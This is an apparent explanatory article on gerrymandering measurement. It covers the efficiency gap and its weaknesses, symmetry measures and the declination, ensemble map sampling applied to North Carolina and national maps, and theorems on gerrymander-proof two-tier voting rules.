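If a party gets 80% of the votes and every seat, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, a gap of 10% against that party, even though it could not have won more seats. The gap counts against any party that wins every seat with more than 75% of the votes. Bernstein and Duchin calculate that when a party's vote share is above 79%, every possible map exceeds the 8% limit.

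Stephanopoulos and McGhee reply that elections in which one party wins more than 75% of the total vote are rare and easy to set aside. No party had done so in a state legislative election since 1982, and it had happened in only 18 of 800 congressional cases, all in the South or in states with fewer than four districts. Tapp thinks a sound formula should handle extreme cases too, and argues for a revised one.

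One possible revision divides each party's wasted votes by that party's total votes. In the 80% example, the larger party wastes 37.5% of its votes and the smaller party wastes all of them, so the disadvantage now falls on the party without seats. Map 3 also scores zero, because A wastes 200 of its 400 votes and B wastes 300 of its 600. With equal turnout, the two rates are equal only when seats are proportional to votes. The revision therefore fixes the extreme cases, but it also changes the standard of fairness from the double bonus to proportionality.

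States with few districts pose a different problem because one seat changes the gap so much. In a tied election with three districts, the only possible gaps are 17% and 50%, in either direction, so every map exceeds 8%. Bernstein and Duchin counted 21 states with four or fewer congressional districts. The two-seat limit avoids these false alarms but makes the test almost useless in states with so few districts, since even a party that won all three districts with half the votes would have a gap of just 1.5 seats.

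### Close races

When a district of 100 voters splits 51 to 49, the winner wastes one vote and the loser wastes 49. If two voters change sides, the imbalance reverses. Close districts can therefore change the score sharply even if the mapmaker had no partisan aim. In *Quantifying Partisan Gerrymandering*, Cover (2018) argues that this sensitivity would discourage even an honest mapmaker from drawing competitive districts. Both parties waste the same number of votes only when the split is 75 to 25, so a map made entirely of such districts scores zero, as Bernstein and Duchin point out.

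The two maps in the earlier example of a party expecting 450 of 1,000 votes show how much this can matter:

| Expected votes for the party | Gap if the forecast is right | Gap after a 5-point swing against it |
|---|---|---|
| 54 in eight units, 9 in two | +40% | −30% |
| 60 in seven units, 10 in three | +30% | +40% |

Under the bolder map, the party loses all its seats in the swing, so the efficiency gap now favors the other party. Under the more cautious map, the party keeps its seats with fewer votes, so the gap grows and the map becomes the same as Map 2.

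McGhee replies that the advantage itself is volatile, and that a good measure should show this. Volatility is common; in McGhee's earlier research, a map's gap in one election only weakly predicted its gap in the next. The sensitivity test deals with the problem by clearing maps whose gap could switch to favoring the other party. The bolder map would pass and the cautious one would fail, even though the same party might have drawn both for the same purpose. That makes sense if a court wants to prevent lasting advantages, but less so if it wants to punish bad intentions.

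*Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) suggests instead reporting the range of efficiency gaps for election results close to the actual one. The Wisconsin challengers made a similar check, and Tapp reports that the state's large gap persisted in simulated elections with random swings.

### Unequal turnout

Stephanopoulos and McGhee hold that any measure of gerrymandering should obey what they call the *efficiency principle*. If a party wins more seats with the same share of the votes, its score should improve. If it needs more votes to win the same seats, its score should get worse. The short formula plainly does this. But it assumes equal turnout, and Veomett shows that the original count of wasted votes can violate the principle without it:

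| | Units A wins | Units A loses | Total votes, A to B | Wasted votes, A to B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First election | Five, each 52–48 | Five, each 48–52 | 500–500 | 250–250 | 0 |
| Second election | Six, each 52–48 | Four, each 72–78 | 600–600 | 300–300 | 0 |

Party A has half the votes in both elections and wins one more seat in the second, but its efficiency gap stays at zero. The units it loses have 150 votes each in the second election instead of 100, so it wastes 72 votes in each defeat instead of 48, which offsets the extra seat.

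Veomett also derives a formula that allows for turnout:

gap = (S − 1/2) − 2(V − 1/2) + S(1 − S)(1 − r) / [S(1 − r) + r],

where r is the average turnout in the units A lost, divided by the average in the units it won. When turnout is equal, r is 1 and the last term disappears. In the second election r is 1.5 and S is 0.6, so the last term is −0.1, which cancels the +0.1 from the extra seat.

Differences this large occurred in the 2016 congressional elections in Texas, where average turnout was about 263,000 in the districts Republicans won and 178,000 in those Democrats won, a ratio of 1.475. At that ratio, a tied statewide vote would produce a zero gap only if Democrats won about 60% of the seats. Veomett proves that without limits on turnout, a party with any share of the votes between 25% and 75% could have almost any share of the seats and still have a gap of zero. The most extreme illustration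 gives a party nine of ten seats with 27% of the votes, but nine of its districts have three voters each, so it has little bearing on actual elections and is less troubling than the Texas figures.

McGhee has acknowledged the violation and suggested using the short formula as the definition, whatever the turnout. This restores the efficiency principle, but the result is no longer a count of wasted votes. Veomett objects that the formula merely prescribes a seat share for each vote share, and doubts that courts would find this satisfying.

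Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2018) later defended the gap in *The Measure of a Metric*, where they make the efficiency principle the first of four tests for any measure. A measure should also be distinct from other electoral values, apply to a wide range of elections, and fit electoral history. They conclude that the gap meets all four tests in all circumstances. The short formula does always satisfy the efficiency principle, but the definition they began with sometimes violates it.

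### Compact districts

A map may need bizarrely shaped districts to achieve a small efficiency gap, although such shapes have been a warning sign of gerrymandering since Gerry's salamander. In *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering*, Alexeev and Mixon (2017) prove that no method of drawing districts can meet three requirements for every possible arrangement of voters. First, districts must have roughly equal numbers of voters. Second, they must be reasonably compact, meaning that their boundaries are not too long for their area. Third, when the parties are nearly tied, the gap must stay below its maximum of 50% by some fixed margin, however small.

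The proof uses an electorate in which one party has a slight majority in every small neighbourhood. Any compact district large enough to satisfy the first requirement then has nearly the same mix of voters, so the majority party wins every district. It wastes very few votes, while the other party wastes all of its votes.

In an illustration by Alexeev and Mixon, five of every nine voters support A. A computer program that ignores party divides the voters into five compact districts, and A wins all five, with an efficiency gap of more than 38%. Alexeev and Mixon then draw five districts by hand and reduce the gap to about 2%, but the new boundaries twist around small clusters of B voters. On a compactness scale where a circle scores 1, the lowest district score falls from above 0.70 to about 0.12.

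Alexeev and Mixon note that real electorates are not so evenly mixed, and that the same conflict affects any measure, such as proportional representation, that rules out a narrow majority winning every district. In *Expert Q&A*, Stephanopoulos says mapmakers can usually draw a reasonably fair map that also does well on other criteria. Where they cannot, under the test proposed in 2015, the state can defend a large gap by showing that compact districts made it unavoidable.

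### The gap as evidence of intent

Stephanopoulos and McGhee define gerrymandering by its effects and do not claim that the gap reveals a motive. In Massachusetts, for example, if Republicans won 35% of the vote and no seats, the gap would be 20% in the Democrats' favour. But the Massachusetts research found that, in several elections, no lawful map would have given Republicans a seat, whatever the mapmaker wanted.

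Iowa is less extreme. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (2025) reports that the state's gap in 2024 was among its largest since 2000, though the gap had favoured each party at different times. When the study compared the actual map with computer-drawn ones using the 2024 presidential votes, the map's gap fell within the middle half of the range. A gap can therefore be large by historical standards and still be ordinary for the way a state's voters are distributed.

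A small gap also does not show that the mapmaker was neutral. Two parties can agree to protect each other's incumbents by packing both sides' voters equally, and the gap will be close to zero. A mapmaker who spreads their own party's supporters too thinly may produce a gap that favours the other party.

In Wisconsin, the district court had plenty of evidence besides the efficiency gap that the legislature meant to disadvantage Democrats. The state argued that Democrats wasted votes because they were concentrated in cities. The challengers answered with many randomly drawn maps of the state, and the actual map's efficiency gap was high compared with their average. Since voters lived in the same places on every map, their concentration in cities could not by itself explain the difference.

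## Other measures and comparison with many possible maps

The efficiency gap is based on the idea that both parties should waste the same number of votes. Political scientists have developed other measures based on different ideas of fairness, and the measures sometimes give opposite results for the same map. Partly for this reason, many researchers prefer to compare a map with thousands of alternatives for the same voters.

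### Symmetry, the median and the declination

*Partisan symmetry* means that if two parties exchanged vote shares, they would exchange seat shares too. In an example from *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020), if Republicans win 40% of the seats with 30% of the votes, Democrats should also win 40% of the seats with 30% of the votes. A party may win more or less than its proportional share of seats, as long as the other party would win the same share with the same vote.

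Since the parties never swap vote shares, the analyst has to construct the second election. The usual method is *uniform swing*, which adds the same number of percentage points to a party's share in every unit. On the three maps from the last section, A has 40% of the votes. To find out how many units B would win with 40%, we add 20 points to A's share in every unit, which raises A to 60% overall. On Map 3, this takes A from 70% to 90% in four units and from 20% to 40% in the other six. B would therefore win six units with 40% of the votes, while A wins four with the same share.

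The *mean–median difference* is a party's median share across the units minus its mean share. By this measure, a map is fair if half the votes would win half the seats. On Map 2, A's median share is 55% and its mean is 40%, a difference of +15 points. Under uniform swing, A would keep its majority of units as long as it had more than 35% of the votes.

Warrington introduced the *declination*, which is based on the pattern that packing and cracking produce. The analyst ranks the units by B's share of the vote and plots them from left to right. One line runs from the average of the units B lost to the point where B's losses end and its wins begin, at a height of 50%. Another runs from that point to the average of the units B won. The declination is the difference between the angles of the two lines, divided by 90 degrees. A map counts as fair if the two lines form a single straight line. If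 B loses many units narrowly and wins a few by landslides, the second line is much steeper than the first. On Map 2 the angles are about 8 and 72 degrees, which gives +0.70 in A's favour. On Map 3 both are 45 degrees, so the declination is zero.

In this table, positive scores favour A:

| | Units A wins with 40% | Units B would win with 40% | Efficiency gap | Median minus mean | Declination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
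| Map 1 | 0 | 0 | −30% | 0 | Undefined |
| Map 2 | 7 | 3 | +40% | +15 points | +0.70 |
| Map 3 | 4 | 6 | +10% | −20 points | 0 |

Map 2 is the only map for which every measure leads to the same conclusion. Under Map 1, A wins nothing with 40% of the votes, but the map is perfectly symmetric because B would also win nothing with 40%. The declination is undefined for Map 1 because A has no wins to average.

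Map 3 is proportional, but it favours A by the efficiency gap, B by the mean–median difference and neither by the declination. The measures differ because A wins exactly four units with any vote share between 20% and 70%. Four units is proportional if A has 40% of the vote, but far too few if it has 60%. The efficiency gap depends only on the election that took place, whereas the symmetry measures also reflect hypothetical elections.

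### The dispute over Utah

DeFord and colleagues tested symmetry measures on real votes and argued that they can misidentify which party a map favours. Their clearest case is Utah, where voters in 2018 approved partisan symmetry as a criterion for judging new maps. The state has four congressional districts, and Republicans won 71.55% of its two-party vote in the 2016 Senate race. Of 100,000 computer-drawn maps, about 94% gave Republicans all four seats. The other 5,734 gave Democrats one seat, and the mean–median difference favoured Republicans by more than 3.4 points on every one of them. Requiring good symmetry scores would therefore have left Democrats with no seats.

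This follows from arithmetic. Suppose the Republican shares in the four districts are 49%, 76%, 79% and 82%, so that Democrats win one district. The mean is 71.5% and the median is 77.5%, a difference of +6 points. For the difference to be zero with the same mean and the same Democratic district, the most Republican district would have to be 94% Republican. But a district made up of Utah's most Republican precincts, wherever they are, would be only 88.8% Republican.

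DeFord and colleagues also prove that, under uniform swing, a map is perfectly symmetric exactly when a party's district vote shares are arranged symmetrically around their midpoint. Shares of 37%, 47%, 57% and 67% meet this condition, but replacing 67% with 60% breaks it. A mapmaker can easily exploit this. A party with 26% of the votes in three units, 55% in four and 84% in three wins seven of the ten units under a perfectly symmetric map. If turnout is 20% lower in the units it wins, it can do this with only about 53% of all votes. Using North Carolina's 2016 Senate votes, 53% of which went to Republicans, the researchers found maps that gave Republicans 11 of the 13 seats and still ranked among the most symmetric 2%.

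Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2021), in *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems*, reply that a map's fairness depends on the future elections held under it. They imagine four districts where Democrats won 10%, 15%, 20% and 55% of the vote in the last election. With an average of 25%, Democrats won one seat, the most any map could give them. But if the state became evenly divided, they would still win only one. The map therefore favours Republicans in a tied election and Democrats in an election like the last one. Katz and colleagues would calculate the bias at every vote share, with estimates of uncertainty, and focus on the range where future elections are likely to fall.

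This resolves the apparent contradiction but gives up the simple score that reformers wanted to write into law. It also leaves little reason to use the score for a tied election in Utah. The Republican share would have to fall to zero in 199 of the state's 2,123 precincts for the parties to trade places under uniform swing. Katz and colleagues themselves call bias at 50% a highly limited measure in such a case. In *Rejoinder* (2023), they complained that DeFord and colleagues had not addressed their corrections.

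### Extreme maps with acceptable scores

A legal limit on any of these measures gives a mapmaker a new problem, which is to find the most favourable map within the limit. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, showed how easy this can be. Their program makes ten random changes to a map, keeps whichever version wins the chosen party the most seats, and starts again from there. They ran it on the congressional districts and both legislative chambers of six states, allowing scores of up to 8% for the efficiency gap and the mean–median difference and 16% for the declination, whose scale is twice as wide. For Texas, which then had 36 congressional seats, they found the following:

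| Limit imposed | Most Republican seats | Most Democratic seats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 16 |
| Mean–median difference | 34 | 16 |
| Declination | 31 | 13 |
| Efficiency gap | 30 | 13 |

The mean–median limit did not restrict either party. The other two did, though they still allowed Republicans to win 30 or 31 seats. The figure for the efficiency gap overstates what its inventors, Stephanopoulos and McGhee, would have permitted, because they proposed 8% only for state legislatures. Their two-seat limit for congressional maps would be about 5.6% in Texas, and they also wanted a sensitivity test. Pennsylvania's lower house is a fairer example. The researchers found a map there that stayed within every limit and gave Democrats 98 of the 203 seats, the most they could find on any map.

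Stricter limits would exclude more of the extreme maps, except for limits on the mean–median difference, which hardly changes with the number of seats won. *Bounds and Bugs* (2024) reports the same weakness in partisan bias, which compares a party's seats with half the total when the vote is tied. But suitable limits differ between states. On neutral, computer-drawn maps of Pennsylvania's lower house, the efficiency gap always favoured Republicans, whereas in Texas it could favour either party. Setting the right limit for a state therefore requires a large sample of its possible maps.

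Once such a sample exists, the other measures add little. Ratliff and colleagues found that the efficiency gap and the declination identified the same unusual maps as a count of seats. Even with a sample, the mean–median difference missed Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, which the state's supreme court had struck down, and flagged three maps whose seat counts were ordinary. When no sample is available, Ratliff and colleagues recommend the GEO metric, which they helped to devise. It counts how many more districts a party could make competitive through plausible exchanges of votes between neighbouring districts, but mapmakers can game it too.

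### How to draw thousands of maps

An *ensemble* is a large computer-drawn sample of lawful maps used as a standard of comparison. To make one, the analyst first represents the state as a network, with a point for each precinct and a link between each pair of neighbouring precincts. The analyst then writes the legal requirements as conditions a program can check. Districts must be connected, have nearly equal populations and usually be compact. Other rules may cover splitting counties or districts where minority voters can elect their preferred candidates.

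The program starts from one lawful map and changes it repeatedly at random. The leading method is *recombination*, which merges two neighbouring districts and redivides the merged area. To do this, the program draws a random *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the area's precincts without forming a loop. Removing any link from the tree leaves two connected pieces. If their populations are nearly equal, they become the new districts, and the program moves on to another pair. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, used 300,000 such steps for each number of districts it considered, keeping every district within 5% of the ideal population.

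Suppose the units on the three-by-three grid are its three rows. Merging the top two gives a block of six squares, which can be cut into two connected units of three squares in three ways: back into rows, or into either of two pairs of L-shapes. By merging different pairs in turn, the walk can reach all ten connected maps. Emre, Jerison and Veomett (2026), in *Connectivity of Districting Metagraphs*, prove that the walk can reach every connected map on three-row grids of any length with three equal districts. They also construct an infinite family of networks on which the walk can never reach some lawful maps.

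Finally, the analyst applies the same precinct votes to every map in the ensemble, counts each party's seats, and compares the enacted map with the resulting distribution. If nearly all the alternatives give the mapmaker's party fewer seats than the enacted map does, geography alone cannot explain the party's advantage, as the challengers argued in Wisconsin.

### North Carolina

In 2012, Democrats won more than half of the votes for Congress in North Carolina but only four of the 13 seats. In 2016, the legislature drew a new map, the one at issue in *Rucho v. Common Cause*. According to *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025), its partisan properties were similar to the old map's, but it scored much better on measures of shape. In *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina*, Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2018) compared these two maps, and a third that a bipartisan panel of retired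 judges had drawn as an exercise, with an ensemble of possible maps.

They took their criteria from a bill that had passed the state House in 2015 but never became law. Each map received a penalty score

J = w₁ × population + w₂ × compactness + w₃ × county splits + w₄ × minority representation,

where each term grows as the map departs further from the criterion and the weights w set the relative importance of the four. The chance of drawing a map was proportional to e^(−J), so the program favoured maps that met the criteria well. It moved one precinct at a time across a district border instead of recombining whole districts. From more than 150,000 maps, the researchers kept the 24,518 that also met fixed limits, such as a population within 1% of the ideal in every district.

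They then counted the seats Democrats would have won on each map:

| Democratic seats | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, with 2012 votes | 0 | 0 | 89 | 2,875 | 9,455 | 9,690 | 2,288 | 121 |
| Maps, with 2016 votes | 1 | 162 | 6,861 | 13,510 | 3,881 | 103 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the legislature's maps gave Democrats four seats with the 2012 votes and three with the 2016 votes. Fewer than 1% of the sampled maps gave them so few in either year. The judges' map gave them six seats with the 2012 votes and four with the 2016 votes, as did 39% and 28% of the sampled maps, respectively.

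The ensemble also shows how the legislature achieved this. When the districts of the 2016 map are ranked from lowest to highest Democratic share in 2016, the tenth has 43.9% and the eleventh 66.6%. These two positions average 54.6% and 57.5% on the sampled maps. The legislature had packed Democrats into three districts and cracked them across several others. Herschlag and colleagues also examined about 2,500 small variations on each map. Moving the boundaries slightly made the legislature's maps less extreme but hardly affected the judges' map, which suggests that the legislature had chosen its boundaries very precisely.

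The findings barely changed when the researchers removed the compactness limit. This matters because neither of the legislature's maps was compact enough to qualify for the ensemble, so their shapes could have explained their unusual results. The findings also held for other statewide elections between 2012 and 2016. North Carolina is a useful check on the method because Republican legislators had openly aimed for ten seats, which means the ensemble detected a known gerrymander.

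### How far the biases cancel nationally

*Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of comparison to the maps that states drew after the 2020 census. It simulated 5,000 sets of districts under each state's own rules. Compared with this baseline, the actual maps gave Republicans an expected 8.6 more seats across some states and Democrats 6.2 more across others, for a net Republican advantage of about 2.3 seats. Much of the Republican gain came from Texas, Florida and Ohio, and nearly two of the Democratic seats came from Illinois.

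The parties' gains mostly cancelled out in the national total, but competition still fell. Only 34 districts were highly competitive, compared with 50 on the neutral maps. An extra percentage point of the national vote brought a party 7.8 seats on average, rather than the 9.2 it would bring on the neutral maps. A Democratic gerrymander in Illinois also did not give Democrats in Texas any more local representation.

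Even the neutral maps favoured Republicans. Democrats would have needed 50.9% of the national vote to win half the seats, compared with 51.1% on the actual maps. Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* that where voters lived was worth about 14 seats to Republicans on the maps drawn after the 2010 census and about 10 on those drawn after 2020. They estimated that the net effect of gerrymandering after 2020 was close to zero in a tied national election, but found a Republican advantage when they assumed that Democrats won 51.5% of the vote. The size of a map's bias therefore depends partly on the assumed national vote.

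These estimates describe the maps before the 2025–26 redrawing. Schoof compared the 2026 maps with neutral maps and found a net Republican advantage of 10 seats. The earlier estimate was 2.3 seats, but differences in method may account for some of the increase.

In Texas, the main question in court was whether the legislature had sorted voters by race. Duchin (2025), in *Report on Congressional Plan C2333*, compared the new districts around the largest cities with randomly generated districts covering the same areas. Duchin concluded that the pursuit of partisan advantage without regard to race did not explain the changes. The new map was more compact than the 2021 map on all three of Duchin's measures, so it might have seemed an improvement to someone checking only for odd shapes. A federal court blocked the map as a probable racial gerrymander, but the Supreme Court suspended that order,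 according to the Data and Democracy Research Initiative's *Texas congressional (LULAC v. Abbott)*.

### Which maps belong in the comparison

Whether a map looks unusual depends on which maps it is compared with. In the nine-voter example, b wins on 21% of all partitions but on 40% of the connected maps of the clustered neighbourhood, so the connection rule alone makes a map that elects b look much less unusual.

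Real laws leave the analyst many such choices. A statute may require "reasonably compact" districts without specifying how compact, or whether a map that easily meets the standard should count for more than one that barely does. Herschlag and colleagues write that there is no "correct" distribution of maps to sample from, so they repeated the analysis with other criteria and weights, as an expert in court can also do.

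The sampling method also affects which maps appear. Recombination tends to produce compact districts even without a rule requiring them, because compact areas have more spanning trees. Four precincts in a square have four spanning trees, compared with one for four precincts in a line. This matters little in a case as lopsided as North Carolina's, but it could change the conclusion in a close one. *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (2026) describes a state legislative map with an expected 105 Democratic seats, just outside the simulated range of 97 to 104. A sensitivity check suggested that slightly more compact simulations would not have changed the conclusion, but such a check is essential when the margin is one seat.

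The choice of which votes to use in measuring competitiveness can matter just as much. Rodden, in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?*, notes that a New York Times analysis using only the 2024 presidential vote found that the number of competitive districts in Texas fell from two to none after the latest redrawing. With Rodden's broader measure, the number rose from two to four.

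### Why a typical map may be unfair

An ensemble can show that a mapmaker departed from what the law and geography would normally produce, but the normal result may itself be unfair. If a state's redistricting rules favour one party, every simulated map has the same bias, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect it. In Utah, a typical map gives no seats to a party with 28% of the votes. People who value proportional representation will object to that result even though it is typical.

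Katz and colleagues object to ensembles for a related reason. They think it is backward to vary the map while holding past votes fixed, because the map is settled and future votes are unknown. They point out that someone who thinks the Electoral College is unfair would take little comfort from learning that most other ways of dividing America into states would be worse. This is a good objection to using an ensemble to define fairness. It is weaker when the ensemble is used to judge what a mapmaker did, since the mapmaker chose the boundaries but not where people live.

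The choice among typical maps can also change the result. With recent votes in Iowa, about 69% of simulated maps gave Republicans all four congressional seats, and the rest gave Democrats at least one. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* presents one map of each kind, both more compact than the actual map. A commission that ignored party could have adopted either. The Daily Herald reported in 2025 that California's citizen commission drew its congressional map without political data and that the map still favoured Democrats. McGhee told the newspaper that a neutral process can easily produce a partisan outcome unless the rules require the map to meet a measure of fairness.

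## Two-tier rules that no regrouping can change

Comparing a map with thousands of others can expose an extreme one, but the choice between two ordinary maps can still decide who wins a seat. A more radical remedy would be a voting rule whose result does not depend on the map. Such rules exist, but none is fit for an election if the top tier receives only a list of unit winners. The rules that work give the top tier more information about the votes in each unit.

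### Two modest conditions

Bervoets and Merlin looked for these rules in the model described at the start, where the top rule uses only the list of unit winners. A mapmaker can vary the sizes of the units but not their number, and each unit can have its own method of picking a winner. Their main condition is that the rule be gerrymander-proof, meaning that the same candidate wins under every partition.

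A mapmaker can turn any partition into any other by moving one voter at a time, so the condition means that no single voter can change the result by moving to another unit. It also applies when voters choose their own unit, as American university students can when they decide whether to vote in their home state or the state where they study.

The other condition, *local unanimity*, requires that a candidate who receives every vote in a unit wins that unit. It places no restriction on divided units or on the top rule.

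Bervoets and Merlin prove that a rule meeting both conditions either elects the same candidate whatever the ballots or lets every voter change the result of a unanimous vote by being the only one to vote differently. The new winner need not be that voter's choice.

The theorem holds for any number of candidates. The five voters from the first section are enough to show how the proof works for two candidates. Three of them vote for a and two for b, and they are divided into three units.

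1. The partition aaa / b / b produces the list (a, b, b), while aa / a / bb produces (a, a, b). Local unanimity decides every unit, and the voters are the same, so the top rule must pick the same winner from both lists. Similar regroupings show that it must pick the same candidate from every list that contains both names. Call that candidate z.
2. Suppose everyone votes for a except one person. If that person is alone in a unit, both names are on the list and z wins. It makes no difference who the dissenter is.
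3. If everyone votes for a, the list contains only a. Either z wins here too, and no lone dissenter can change the result, or the other candidate wins, and any voter can. The same is true of a unanimous vote for b. If nobody can overturn either unanimous vote, z always wins and the rule is constant.

It is also impossible for z to win every divided vote but lose both unanimous ones. Suppose one unit consists of an a voter and a b voter. If everyone else votes for a, the electorate is divided, so z must win and both names must be on the list. The mixed unit must therefore elect b. If everyone else votes for b, the mixed unit must elect a for the same reason. But its two ballots are the same in both cases, so it cannot elect different winners.

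With two candidates, then, the only rules left are the constant ones and four *unanimity rules*, under which one particular unanimous vote elects one candidate and every other combination of votes elects the rival. Two of these are perverse, because a candidate wins only if everybody votes for the opponent. The other two give every voter a veto. Mori interprets a similar rule as protecting the status quo, which survives if even one person prefers it.

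### Odd and even

This result may depend on local unanimity, so Bervoets and Merlin replaced it with the weaker requirement that a unit with only one voter elects that voter's choice. This adds only one new family, the *parity rules*. Under one of them, candidate *a* wins a unit by getting an odd number of votes there, and wins the election by winning an odd number of units.

Here are the results for the five voters under three partitions, with the unit winners in brackets:

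| Rule at both levels | aaa / b / b | a / aab / b | abb / a / a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | b (a, b, b) | a (a, a, b) | a (b, a, a) |
| a needs every vote | b (a, b, b) | b (a, b, b) | b (b, a, a) |
| a needs an odd number | a (a, b, b) | a (a, b, b) | a (a, a, a) |

Officials can find out whether everyone voted for a by checking whether every unit voted unanimously for a. They can find out whether the total number of a votes is odd by counting the units with an odd number of a votes, because the total is odd exactly when that count is odd. A list of each unit's winner is not enough to find out whether a has an overall majority, because it omits the margins.

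A parity rule would be absurd in practice because any one voter who switched sides would change the winner, while two who switched together would leave the winner unchanged. Bervoets and Merlin do not recommend it, but its appearance among gerrymander-proof rules shows that the problem comes from gerrymander-proofness itself.

### Weighting units by size

The top rule in this model does not depend on how many people each unit contains. Chambers (2007), in *Consistent representative democracy*, instead gave each unit's winner as many votes as the unit has voters. Chambers also required that the same rule apply at both levels and to electorates of any size, and that it treat voters alike and respect unanimity.

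Majority rule still fails, as the five-voter example with weighted units showed. When the number of options is finite, only what Chambers calls *partial priority rules* remain. Under these rules, each voter can veto certain options, and any disagreement leads to a predetermined fallback. For instance, a town might build a bridge or a tunnel only if everyone votes for it, and otherwise build nothing. No regrouping could change the result, but a single voter could block both projects.

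Letting voters rank all the options does not help either. According to Bervoets and Merlin's survey, Perote-Peña found that no gerrymander-proof rule based on such rankings could respect unanimity while treating all voters alike and all options alike. Perote-Peña did find rules that met the other conditions if voters could be treated differently.

Mori (2026) proved a similar theorem for rankings of four or more options, with units weighted in proportion to their size and an unlimited pool of potential voters. The impossibility also holds with infinitely many options. If voters can also express preferences between lotteries, three options are enough for it to hold.

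Rankings fail because they do not record how strongly a unit prefers one option to another. Suppose one voter prefers x to y, another is indifferent, and a third prefers y to x. If all three are counted together, x and y tie. If the first two share a unit, that unit prefers x and counts as two voters who prefer x, so x wins two to one. Mori uses this kind of example against the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking.

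If a rule did not have to treat voters equally, a hierarchy of dictators would give the same result under every grouping. The highest-ranking person in each unit would decide its preference, and the highest-ranking person overall would decide the final one.

### Units of equal size

Bervoets and Merlin's first proof relies on units with a single voter, which no modern electoral law would allow. An earlier result by Laffond and Lainé does not need such units. In their model, all units are equal in size, and the numbers of voters and units are both odd. Voters rank at least three options, each unit compares the options in pairs by majority vote, and a second majority vote across units combines the results. They showed that this procedure can contradict a direct majority vote on the same rankings. Their result excludes majority methods, but not every possible rule.

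In 2012, Bervoets and Merlin could extend their two-candidate theorem only to equal units of exactly two voters. They expected larger units to require additional assumptions or different methods. The theorem does not hold unchanged for units of three, because of a parity rule that elects a when the number of votes for a is odd and b when it is even. This rule satisfies local unanimity in such units, since a wins with all three votes and b wins when a has none. With nine voters, five of them for a, in three equal units, using the parity rule at both tiers elects a under all 280 partitions.

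In their later paper on vote swapping, Bervoets and Merlin fix the size of every unit, though the sizes may differ. They require that a candidate needs at least one vote to win a unit and at least one unit to win the election, and that no single voter can overturn unanimity. No rule that meets these requirements and ignores voters' names inside each unit is gerrymander-proof. The parity rule doesn't meet them because it lets any voter overturn unanimity. Neither paper gives a complete list of the gerrymander-proof rules for units of three or more voters, but the theorem shows that any such rule that ignores names inside each unit must violate at least one of these requirements.

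Their example has six voters in two units of three, and both units use the same rule. Suppose candidate a wins the election when each candidate wins one unit.

- If aab elected b, then aab / bbb would give both units to b, and b would win. The same people regrouped as abb / abb must therefore also elect b, so abb would have to go to b as well. But then aab / abb would elect b, although aaa / bbb, with the same voters, elects a. So aab must elect a.
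- It follows that aab / bbb elects a, because each candidate wins one unit. Regrouped as abb / abb, these voters must still elect a, so abb must elect a too.

Candidate a now needs only one vote to win a unit and only one unit to win the election. Candidate b needs all six votes, so this is the unanimity rule again.

Free unit sizes and missing weights therefore make the problem worse but don't cause it. Restricting how mapmakers choose the partition, instead of changing the voting rule, also has limits. Puppe and Tasnádi (2015) prove in *Axiomatic districting* that if a method of choosing maps treats the parties alike, it must either consider more than the number of districts each party wins or treat a region inconsistently with its parts.

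### Letting the margin through

Chambers shows how much more information the top rule needs. If a rule respects unanimity, treats voters alike and is gerrymander-proof with size weights, then either all elections in which votes are divided between x and y have the same outcome, or every different proportion of votes leads to a different outcome. A finite list of winners cannot provide a separate outcome for every proportion, but the exact composition of an assembly can.

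If the possible results include lotteries between two candidates, some gerrymander-proof rules come remarkably close to majority rule. They replace the ordinary average of the votes with

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g⁻¹([g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)] / n),

where xᵢ is 1 for a vote for a and 0 for a vote for b, and f is the probability that a wins. The function g rises steadily from 0 to 1. The trick is to make it rise steeply near both ends and hardly at all in between. For example, let g(0.01) be 0.49 and g(0.99) be 0.50, with straight lines connecting these points to each other and to the ends.

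A unit that votes aab now reports a 99.3% chance for a, and one that votes abb reports 0.7%, so each unit has almost chosen its own winner. If the top tier uses the same formula and weights units by size, a's chance is 99.1% under both aaa / abb / abb and aab / aab / abb. The decimals pass each unit's exact tally to the top tier, so no partition can change the result.

For any maximum number of voters, Chambers can bring such a rule as close to majority rule as desired. But a unit would have to send a representative committed to a lottery even though each of its voters wants one candidate or the other, and Chambers doubts that many politicians would be disinterested enough. The approach also fails with three or more options if support for one option must not depend on how voters divide between the others, because proportional representation is then the only such rule.

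### Compensatory seats

The simplest proportional system treats the whole country as one unit, as the Netherlands does for its 150-seat lower house. Many countries also want regional representatives, so they fill most seats locally and use the rest, called *compensatory* or levelling seats, to bring the parties' totals closer to the national vote. National seats filled in a separate count don't compensate for the local results. Russia fills 225 seats in local contests and another 225 from party lists in this way, so a party that gains from the local boundaries keeps its gain.

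*Impossibility Theorem for Two-Tier Electoral Systems* (Holdum and Klausen, 2026) describes how Iceland fills the 63 seats in its parliament. Six regional units elect 54 members by the *D'Hondt method*, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives seats to the largest quotients. Officials then calculate quotients the same way from the national vote totals and mark one of a party's quotients for each seat it won regionally. The remaining nine seats, called compensatory seats, go to the largest unmarked quotients.

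If all 54 marked quotients are among the 63 largest, each party wins the same number of seats as it would have in a single national count. This happened in 2024, when the lowest-ranked regional seat was 59th. Moving voters between units would not have changed the parties' totals as long as the compensatory seats could still correct the regional results. If a marked quotient had ranked 64th or lower, the party would have kept its extra seat at another party's expense, and the boundaries could have affected the totals.

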